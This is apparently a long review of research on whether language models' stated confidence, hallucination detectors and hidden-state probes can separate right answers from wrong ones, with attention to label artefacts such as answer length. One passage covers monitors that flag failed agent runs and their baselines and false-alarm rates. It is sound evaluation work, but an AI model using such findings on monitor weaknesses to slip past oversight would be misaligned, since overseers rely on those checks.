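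The pre-registered plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on false answers. Nearly all of the 1,107 remaining questions had a high confidence target, so the model could do well in training by always stating high confidence. The AUROC fell to 0.509, and accuracy on new questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

Cacioli then removed the filter, which was not part of the plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled targets scored 0.501, so the gain came from the targets, not the training format. The trained model rated almost every answer either 95% or 5%. Answers rated 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and answers rated 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Accuracy was again lower than before training, at 49.7%. On multiple-choice questions from a benchmark absent from the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to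 0.616.

The study also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for self-consistency over ten samples. But its self-consistency score counts how many samples match the correct answer, not how many match each other, so calculating it requires already knowing the answer.

Another approach is to find the parts of a model that inflate its confidence and change them. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied questions that two models with 3 billion parameters had answered wrongly but confidently. They replaced each wrong answer with the correct one and selected the cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for high confidence ratings. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of the difference.

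Holding the ten most important components of Llama-3.2-3B at average values improved the model's calibration on a set of factual questions. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 57 percentage points to 1.8. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), fell from 0.495 to 0.161.

These figures don't show that the ratings became better at identifying errors. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence would also have a Brier score of 0.16, although its ratings couldn't identify any errors.

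### More confident when wrong

In a narrow test of six models, three stated higher confidence in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave the models three short answers that students aged 17, 28 and 45 had written to an exam question about happiness, and asked them to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence. The correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.27 for GPT-4o, −0.21 for Grok 4.5 and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, and 0.12 for Claude Fable 5.

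Lee analysed 3,225 responses, all about the same three texts. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal one, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. If a model is most confident about the text it misreads, asking it hundreds of times will produce a clear negative correlation that might disappear with three other texts. The correlations also treat the three matches in a session as independent, although a model that swaps two students gets both wrong. The test shows that the ranking can reverse when surface features mislead a model, but not how often that happens.

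### Near-perfect scores on 99 trivia questions

Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well. They gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which stated their confidence with each answer. The AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Agreement with three further samples was a weaker signal, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models often repeated their mistakes. All three extra samples repeated four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight.

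The study's main weakness is the small number of errors. Each of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers accounts for a ninth of the pairs used to compute its AUROC. If the model had given one of them more confidence than any right answer, that error alone would have lowered its AUROC by 0.11. The researchers also checked by hand only the answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answer it had marked right. They reclassified four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's as right and dropped one disputed question. Some corrections were clearly justified, such as accepting "Hazell" for "James Hazell".

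The questions were also easy for these models, which got 91% and 92% right. A model that always states high confidence will seem well calibrated on such questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* that five small models overstated their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. On easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probability or better. But easy questions don't guarantee good discrimination. The small models in Cacioli's saturation study scored much lower on questions from the same trivia collection, so the model and the way of asking probably matter too.

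Small changes in wording also affected the ratings. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with equivalent prompts, such as one asking for the chance that the answer was wrong, the ratings of 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. If a company used such a threshold to decide which answers a person should check, rewording the question would change some of the answers selected.

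### Results for current frontier models

Results for newer models on harder tasks mostly fall between these extremes. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about how land has changed over four decades of satellite records. Each model stated a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | AUROC | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
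|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about equally well for Opus and Astra, but Astra's average confidence when wrong is higher than Opus's average when right. A user who applies one threshold to both models would trust many of Astra's errors and reject many of Opus's right answers.

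Opus's stated confidence may distinguish right answers from wrong ones partly because it is lower on harder types of question. Opus was right on 94.2% of the questions it could answer by calculating from the records, with a mean confidence of 0.71, and on 78.8% of the questions that required a map, with a mean confidence of 0.63. The AUROC within each type could therefore be lower than 0.79.

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on a different task, naming the author of a text, even for models that overstated their confidence. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person 27.0% of the time. It stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 86.6% of these were right. They included about 80% of all its right answers but only 5% of its wrong ones, so this single cut-off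 gives an AUROC of about 0.88.

Gemini 4 Argon was right 14.8% of the time, and its mean confidence was 22.3%. It named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in 3.3% of its answers, compared with 0.3% for Fable. The 80% cut-off still gives an AUROC of about 0.90 for Argon, because about 95% of its right answers lie above it. The texts included stories, papers, reviews and Reddit comments, and the models' confidence may partly reflect which kinds of text are easier to attribute.

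Some studies report only how confident models are when they are wrong. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, stated a confidence above 80 for 120 of 167 wrong answers. This overconfidence is a serious problem for anyone who trusts high ratings, but it doesn't determine the AUROC, which also depends on the ratings of right answers. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers between 90 and 100, while Fable's ratings were more spread out.

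Stronger models aren't always better at stating higher confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested each model on 108 forced-choice medical questions. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919, but the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano reached 0.873, ahead of GPT-5 nano at 0.644. Another model made no mistakes, so its AUROC was undefined.

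### The largest comparison, and the effect of timing

Del and colleagues provide some of the most precise estimates, from about 13,600 questions in 17 subjects. Three open reasoning models stated their confidence after answering. The average AUROC was 0.713 for mathematics, 0.738 for science and other technical subjects, and 0.685 for humanities, a group that also included law and business. AUROC was much lower in law (0.574) than in business or engineering (both 0.792).

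Combining stated confidence with self-consistency worked better than using either alone. The researchers ran each question twice and averaged the two signals with equal weight. In mathematics, this gave an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.814 for stated confidence and 0.794 for self-consistency, even though each of those used eight runs. Stated confidence can help distinguish between two answers that the model repeats equally often, and self-consistency can show when a confident answer changes from one run to the next. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a similar average, but their test was too small to rule one out.

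All these results concern ratings of finished answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its confidence on mathematics problems before and after solving them. The AUROC of these ratings was 0.500 before and 0.791 after.

A confidence rating that a model gives before attempting a problem can still be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry and estimate its chance of settling each one. On the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.714. However, they predict whether an attempt will succeed, while a user with a finished proof needs to know whether that proof is correct.

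### When probabilities are available

Some newer models return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer, so users don't need to ask for a number. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six of them on nearly 1,300 questions. The chosen option's probability separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC between 0.784 and 0.901, depending on the model. GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.895, yet it was wrong on 26 of the 979 answers to which it gave a probability of at least 0.90.

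These scores are higher than most of those for stated confidence, but the questions and models differ. A fair comparison must test the signals on the same answers and measure discrimination directly. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that comparing calibration alone can mislead. Stated confidence, an internal signal and agreement between answers had almost the same average calibration error, between 0.036 and 0.043. Yet agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that success rates differed much more between its high and low scores.

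## Hallucination detectors that partly measured answer length

Comparing two signals on the same answers is fair only if the correctness labels are accurate. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but free-text answers are harder because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Several signals seemed good at detecting hallucinations (fluent but false or unsupported statements) partly because long answers were counted as wrong.

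### How a free-text answer gets its label

Having people mark each answer right or wrong is slow and expensive, so many studies automatically compare each answer with a reference answer. Some use a second language model, called the judge, to check whether the two agree, and others measure how many words the two share.

A common measure of shared words is ROUGE-L, a version of a score that was designed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If this series has $c$ words, the answer has $m$ and the reference has $n$, the score is

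$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{m+n}.$$

An answer counts as correct if its score reaches a threshold, such as 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives an example of how this scoring fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so the answer scores 2/13, or about 0.15, and counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words falls below the threshold. The wrong answer "23 episodes", however, scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

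Such labels can make length look like an error detector. Suppose a model gives two one-word answers and two 12-word answers, and one of each pair is right. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so its AUROC is 0.5. But if all the reference answers are one word long, ROUGE-L labels only the short right answer as correct. That answer is shorter than two of the three answers labeled wrong and ties with the third, so the AUROC of length rises to 2.5/3, or 0.83. These labels also inflate the AUROC of other signals that rise with length.

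### Replacing the labels

*The Illusion of Progress* tested how much this matters in practice. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct answered about 11,600 questions from the collections NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. The researchers labelled the answers twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Three people assessed 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions to find out which labels to trust. The sample was chosen to include cases where the two methods disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with people and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.723 and ROUGE-L scored 0.142. The published figures imply that people considered 70 of the 200 answers wrong. Both methods caught 67 of these, but ROUGE-L also rejected 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judge rejected 24. ROUGE-L might do better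 on a random sample, but it also accepted far fewer answers than the judge across all NQ-Open questions: 7.8% of Mistral's answers, compared with 39.0%.

The study then tested six detectors with both sets of labels. Perplexity reflects the average log probability of an answer's tokens. Two others use ten sampled answers. Length-normalized entropy averages the model's uncertainty per token, and semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across different meanings. EigenScore, LogDet and effective rank summarize the geometry of hidden states. The table shows each detector's average AUROC over the three collections, with answer length for comparison.

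| Signal | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
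| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length beat all six detectors for both models. With the judge's labels, every detector did worse for Mistral, while three of the six did slightly better for Llama. The largest drop was in perplexity's score for Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%. The detector's margin over the 0.5 expected from guessing shrank by about three quarters.

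EigenScore and effective rank fell considerably for both models, and both correlate strongly with answer length (0.76 to 0.89). Effective rank does so partly because its value for a text can't exceed the number of tokens. With ROUGE-L labels, its AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open was 0.925, probably because the "wrong" answers were long and had a high effective rank. The researchers had expected hallucinations to have a low one, but none of the paper's AUROCs is below 0.5, which suggests that they reversed any signal that would otherwise have scored below that.

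In another experiment, researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. This added no information, but the AUROC on NQ-Open with ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

Length still helped predict the judge's labels. With five examples of short answers in both models' prompts, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, better than every detector except semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama, the variation in length between samples had an AUROC of 0.751, slightly above EigenScore (0.747) but below perplexity (0.784).

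### Why these label errors don't average out

Random label errors do less damage. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong, and $b$ the share labelled wrong that are really right. If these errors are unrelated to the signal, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-a-b)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Every signal's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the better signal still scores higher. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) likewise found that flipping 15% of the labels at random made detectors look worse than they were.

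*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that when errors in the correctness labels are related to a signal, they can raise or lower that signal's score and change the ranking. The paper also compares eight signals under seven labelling methods, using four models and four datasets. Answer length did well with word-overlap labels but came last with a judge's labels. That is a worse result for length than in *The Illusion of Progress*, so how well length predicts correctness seems to depend on the models and questions.

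Santilli and colleagues list published studies with ROUGE thresholds from 0.1 to 1, and the choice affects how long an accepted answer can be. When the reference is one word, a correct answer of up to 19 words is accepted at a threshold of 0.1, but only the single word is accepted at a threshold of 1.

In their study, judge models agreed best with people on 450 answers. But a judge can also share a bias with the signal it is used to test. If the same model judges the answers and helps compute the signal, its mistakes may affect both and inflate the signal's score.

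### When long answers really contain more errors

Longer answers can also be wrong more often according to human labels. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 signals on four tasks with three models. One task, RAGTruth, uses summaries, answers and descriptions that models wrote based on a supplied text. People marked every passage that the text contradicted or didn't support, and an answer with at least one such passage counts as a hallucination.

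Llama-2-13B hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth. Length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 signals.

Word overlap can't explain this result, since people assigned the labels. A likely reason is that a longer answer has more chances to contain a mistake. If each sentence independently had a 10% chance of containing a mistake, 27% of three-sentence answers and 85% of 18-sentence answers would contain at least one. Length would then predict the label well, even though the sentences in long answers were just as reliable as those in short ones.

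To see what signals other than length add, Agnimo and colleagues divided the answers into five groups by length and calculated each signal's AUROC within the groups. One signal was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities and so tends to fall as an answer gets longer. For Mistral, this signal and a refined version of it had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 within the groups, so length doesn't explain their success on that model. For both Llama models, the AUROCs of these two signals were close to chance or worse.

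Answer length did no better than chance on a task that asked for long factual answers, with an average AUROC of 0.49. Almost all the answers were about equally long because they hit the 256-token limit. On the same task, replacing the judge model changed 28% of the labels for Mistral's answers but hardly changed the ranking of the signals.

### Detectors that find "I don't know" answers

Refusals such as "I don't know" usually count as wrong answers, which can also inflate a detector's score. If refusals make up a share $r$ of the wrong answers, a detector that recognises only refusals will rank them below every right answer and tie the other wrong answers with the right ones. Its AUROC is then $0.5 + r/2$.

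In *The Illusion of Progress*, refusals made up about 27% of Llama's wrong answers on NQ-Open when the model was given examples. A detector that flagged only refusals would have an AUROC of 0.64, almost three quarters of the way from chance (0.5) to the 0.686 that answer length achieved. Refusals are often full sentences, while the examples encouraged answers of a word or two, so length may have predicted errors partly by picking out refusals. Users don't need a detector for refusals, because they can see that the model hasn't answered.

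Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separated expressions of uncertainty from other errors. They took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had failed to answer correctly and asked them again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they counted the error as recoverable. If none did, but the model expressed uncertainty at least once, they put the question in an uncertain group. The remaining errors were persistent and confident.

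On average, seven uncertainty-based detectors scored the uncertain group at 0.61, persistent errors at 0.54 and recoverable errors at 0.43. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed the model to answer "I don't know", most persistent errors moved into the uncertain group. The detectors missed 50.4% of the persistent errors that remained, compared with 30.8% of the uncertain group. The remaining persistent errors are especially dangerous because the model's answers never express doubt.

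However, the group averages differ by less than the individual detectors do, and only about 4% of errors remained persistent and confident after the added instruction. The label also applies to the question, not to the answer that the detector scored, so a model may have answered the original question confidently and expressed doubt only about a paraphrase. A high score for that answer would be a useful warning. The study therefore shows that these detectors respond most to questions on which the model can be led to express doubt, which is not quite the same as detecting a written "I don't know".

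### Agent failures that a fixed guess can locate

Labels can also favour a particular position, as in some tests of monitors for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that handled requests from simulated airline and retail customers. The final state of a database showed whether a run had succeeded. One kind of monitor has to identify the step where a failed run went wrong.

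On three sets of agent failures, always naming the last step as the point of failure was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Picking the step with the most unusual activations was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time. The fixed guess did so well because of how the researchers had labeled the failures. When they replayed 596 failures, they found an action that made the goal unreachable in only 66. In the others, the agent had stopped too early, so the label marked where it stopped, usually at or near the end. On failures with a verified harmful action, the fixed guess was little better than chance. Explaining the labeling rule to a judge model raised its accuracy on one set from 41% to 85%.

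Some methods do beat the best fixed guess. On one part of Who&When, a benchmark of failures in teams of agents, the best published method identifies the right step 52% of the time, compared with 16% for always choosing the first step.

The other kind of monitor detects whether a run failed at all. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far the activations at each step were from the average for successful runs, and used the largest distance as the run's score. On 660 runs, its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.716 for the number of steps, 0.640 for transcript length and 0.551 for a similar distance based on the text. Removing the effect of transcript length lowered the activation score's AUROC to 0.679.

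The researchers didn't remove the effect of the number of steps, although step count was the stronger baseline. Step count could matter because the largest of many distances tends to exceed the largest of a few. In the retail runs, activations had an AUROC of 0.794, compared with 0.585 for the number of steps and 0.456 for transcript length. This suggests that activations add some information, but the 0.794 estimate rests on just 18 successful runs.

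A detector based on internal states also needs to be compared with a text-only detector when the model reads prepared answers instead of writing its own. *PARALLAX* (2026) argues that if the text-only detector does equally well in such a test, the internal-state detector deserves no credit, since both may be responding to the wording.

Even a detector that beats these baselines can produce mostly false alarms. If Naagarajan and Streif's monitor were set to flag 10% of successful runs, and 1% of all runs failed, only 6% of the runs it flagged would be failures.

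## Trained probes on hidden states under the same tests

When an intuitive signal fails, researchers usually replace it with a probe trained on hidden states. On questions about objects in images, these probes beat every other signal for two of three vision-language models. But in text models, an untrained attention score did at least as well as a probe trained on a different dataset. A probe learns from correctness labels, so it can pick up anything that correlates with right answers.

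### What a probe can learn instead of correctness

To train a correctness probe, researchers pair each labelled answer with one hidden state, for example from the last token of the question or the answer. They often train one probe per layer and keep the best, which inflates its score unless they choose the layer on data separate from the test data.

A hidden state can reveal the question's topic and difficulty, how much text the model has written, and which answer it gave. Each may be related to correctness. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones right but only 50% of the hard ones. A probe that only recognises easy questions would have an AUROC of 0.74, even though it uses no information about the answers.

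### The search for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues tried to find a direction for truth in hidden states without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each yes/no question twice, once with the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and once with "no" ($x^-$). Exactly one of the two is true, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1. Training looks for a probe $p$ that minimises

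$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. On average, the resulting probes were about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that any yes/no property of the questions, not only truth, gives a probe with zero loss. When they added the opinion of an invented character to each text, the method often found that opinion instead of the correct answer.

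Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both this method and probes trained on labels. The probes often failed on simple negations of the kinds of statements they had learned from. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that consistency can't distinguish what is true from, for example, what people commonly believe.

### Comparing two answers to the same question

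To rule out difficulty as an explanation, researchers sample several answers to each question and count how often the probe scores a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. Suppose the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$ has one part that depends only on the question and another that depends on the answer:

$$s(q,a) = d(q) + r(q,a).$$

When we subtract the scores of two answers to the same question, $d(q)$ cancels. A probe that only detects easy questions gives both answers the same score, so it does no better than guessing. The comparison needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so there are often few pairs to compare. It also doesn't control for other differences between the answers, such as length.

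Kirin added this test in a November 2026 revision of the paper on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The earlier analysis used each solution up to the line that gives the final answer. But 56% of 1,557 solutions to logic puzzles stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been responding to an answer already in the text instead of predicting one.

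The new analysis used only the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not yet stated an answer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder puzzles and added six facts about each one to the baseline, such as the number of steps in the proof. On these puzzles, the baseline reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (interval −0.006 to 0.109). The baseline is stronger than a real monitor's would be, because one of the six facts was the correct option.

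In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty can't explain this result. But a simple classifier that used only the words of the puzzle and the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the information was also in the visible text.

The probe may mainly detect that the model is about to answer too early. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong solution stated its answer sooner than the right one. The probe was correct on 76% of these pairs but only 52% of the others. The result also didn't clearly extend beyond this model and task. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on school mathematics and 57% of 102 pairs on logic puzzles with a model from the same family, and both results are compatible with guessing.

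An early probe also loses its value if one can wait for the finished answers. When Kirin gave the baseline all four finished answers to each question, including how much they agreed, the early probe added nothing measurable.

Probes distinguish between questions better than between answers to the same question, and the gap is even larger for code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write up to ten programs for each problem and ran tests to see which programs worked. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that used the hidden state after the program had an AUROC of 0.886. A probe that used only the problem, before the model wrote any code, reached 0.891. Among programs for the same problem, the AUROCs were 0.553 and 0.514, respectively.

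For gpt-oss, a probe on the last token of the code distinguished correct from incorrect programs for the same problem with an AUROC of 0.781, but this fell to 0.623 when the programming language changed. Probes like these are more useful for deciding which problems need testing than for choosing the best of several programs.

### When the language or the benchmark changes

Campos and colleagues trained probes on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs for different problems in another language. The probes predicted whether a program works and whether the model's own yes/no verdict on the program is right. The table compares the probes with token-probability confidence, which here comes from the model's verdict.

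| Model and target | Confidence, same language | Confidence, new language | Probe, same language | Probe, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, program | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss, program | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Qwen3-Coder, verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss, verdict | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.774 | 0.668 |

The probes always did worse in a new language. Confidence performed about the same, probably because it isn't fitted to the training programs. For gpt-oss programs, the probe's lead over confidence shrank from 0.163 to 0.002, but for gpt-oss verdicts the probe kept more than half of its lead.

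The verdict probes' performance fell more when the benchmark changed. Moving from LiveCodeBench (algorithm puzzles) to BigCodeBench (practical tasks) reduced the AUROC from 0.699 to 0.480 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.829 to 0.478 for gpt-oss.

The gpt-oss probe may have learned only which verdict the model gave. On LiveCodeBench, 80.4% of the model's programs work, but it accepts only 44.6% of all its programs. Combined with its reported accuracy as a judge, these figures imply that about 89% of its acceptances are right but only 27% of its rejections. A probe that detected only whether the model accepted a program would therefore have an AUROC of 0.81. On BigCodeBench, acceptances are right slightly less often than rejections, and the same probe would score 0.47. These estimates are close to the actual 0.829 and 0.478, although they use only one of the study's three divisions of the data.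 This doesn't explain Qwen3-Coder's 0.699, because on LiveCodeBench its acceptances and rejections are right about equally often.

Some probes transfer better. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, trained a probe that sets most of its weights to zero and so uses fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons (units in the multilayer perceptrons). After training on trivia questions, the probe detected wrong answers across six models with 70% to 84% accuracy on new trivia questions and 66% to 76% on biomedical questions. Probes using the same number of random neurons reached 56% to 68% on trivia and 53% to 67% on biomedical questions. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B failed to transfer to questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, with an accuracy of 43.1%.

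### Probes against output probabilities

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with token-probability confidence on 500 trivia questions, using seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. Confidence had the higher AUROC in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, by 0.023 to 0.101, and the probe was slightly ahead in the two smaller ones. (The paper's text gives the number of models where confidence won as six, and its abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, but neither figure matches the results table.) Confidence won in the larger models even though the researchers reported each probe's best result across five token positions.

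Before the model has written anything, it has already computed probabilities for its first token, so an output signal is available as well as a probe. This weakens Roy and colleagues' argument that probes still have one unique advantage because they work at that stage.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) used such a signal as a baseline in *Confidence Without Cause*. Their probe predicts whether an irrelevant detail makes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct less confident in the correct answer, not whether the model's answer is correct. In one problem about an object's kinetic energy, the prompt also mentions the laboratory's floor area. When the area rose from 10 to 80 m², the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 2.8, although the model still answered correctly.

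Across 135 groups of such prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier trained on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The difference was 0.033, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so it is unclear which is better. The probe's lead would have been much larger against a classifier that used only the words of the prompt, which scored 0.651. Mishra and colleagues also tested the probe on areas of physics absent from its training data. It scored 0.750, but this was not distinguishable from results with shuffled labels.

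Probes show their clearest apparent advantage in medicine. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on about 21,000 questions each, pooled from four datasets. In every model, the probe beat token probability, token entropy and contrast-consistent search.

Two details make the probe's win less clear. For two of the models, token entropy had an AUROC of about 0.3 or less, so it ranked the answers in the wrong order. The probe learned its direction from the labels, so token entropy should be allowed to reverse its ranking. The datasets also differ greatly in difficulty. Meditron-7B was wrong on 74% of the questions from a medical licensing exam but only 5% of those in another dataset.

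The table includes the reversed output signals. It also includes a signal that reveals only which dataset a question came from, whose AUROC can be calculated from the published counts of wrong answers.

| Signal | BioMistral-7B | Meditron-7B | PMC-LLaMA-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.767 | 0.863 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.715 | 0.752 | 0.738 | 0.635 |
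| Better of two output signals, reversed if necessary | 0.736 | 0.693 | 0.737 | 0.764 |
| Dataset alone | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.758 | 0.667 |
| Trained probe, licensing exam only | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.586 | 0.785 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, knowing the dataset is almost as informative as the probe. Contrast-consistent search is less informative than the dataset alone in all four models, which fits the objection that this method can find many properties other than truth.

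Llama's probe did better, with AUROCs of 0.785 on the licensing exam and 0.859 on another set of exam questions, so it must detect something besides the dataset. When trained on one exam and tested on the other, it still scored 0.762 and 0.821. A probe trained on either of the two sets of questions about research papers scored at most 0.593 on the exams.

Another comparison favours probes more clearly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three models 4,000 factual questions and sampled six answers to each. In all three models, a probe used before the model had written anything was better than the entropy of the first answer token at predicting whether any of the six answers would be correct. But the probe was no better than entropy at separating errors the model repeated consistently from errors that varied between samples.

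### Information that the model doesn't use

A hidden state can contain the right answer even when the output is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simple memory task. The prompt assigns "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with hundreds of filler tokens in between, and the model must then recall the first word. The small model Qwen2.5-3B often gave the wrong word.

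The researchers trained a linear probe to identify the correct word in trials where the model had chosen a wrong one from a list of about 50 candidates. With 256 filler tokens, the probe was right 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 12% in the hardest setting, where the prompt assigned several words to the same key and used more filler. A probe on the middle layer recovered the word in only 8% of the easier trials, so the information became readable late in the computation.

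With 1,024 filler tokens, the model gave the right word in none of 400 trials, but it did so in 399 when the researchers repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens.

This probe predicts which word is the answer, not whether a given answer is correct. It was also trained on the correct words, so it learned which of the words in the hidden state to pick, and the model did not have that help. The result shows that the correct word was still present in the hidden state, but not that the model had marked it as the answer. Outside such tasks, a monitor would rarely have a short list of candidates to train on.

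### Reading a signal and steering with it

If a probe's direction controlled correctness, pushing hidden states along it should turn wrong answers into right ones. Roy and colleagues tried this in all seven models, at six strengths each, and corrected no errors, though they pushed at only one layer and one token position at a time. Vankadaru and colleagues compared this kind of steering with control interventions in 16 combinations of model and dataset and found no significant advantage in any of them, though some tests contained few wrong answers. In small tests, Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction, and none consistently improved the answers.

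Sadeghi and Becker show why the best direction for reading truth from a hidden state need not be the best for steering the model. Suppose one unit of the hidden state contains truth plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the noise, so the best probe has the direction (1, −1). But true and false statements differ on average only in the first unit, so pushing along the probe's direction wastes part of the push on the second.

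The researchers tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

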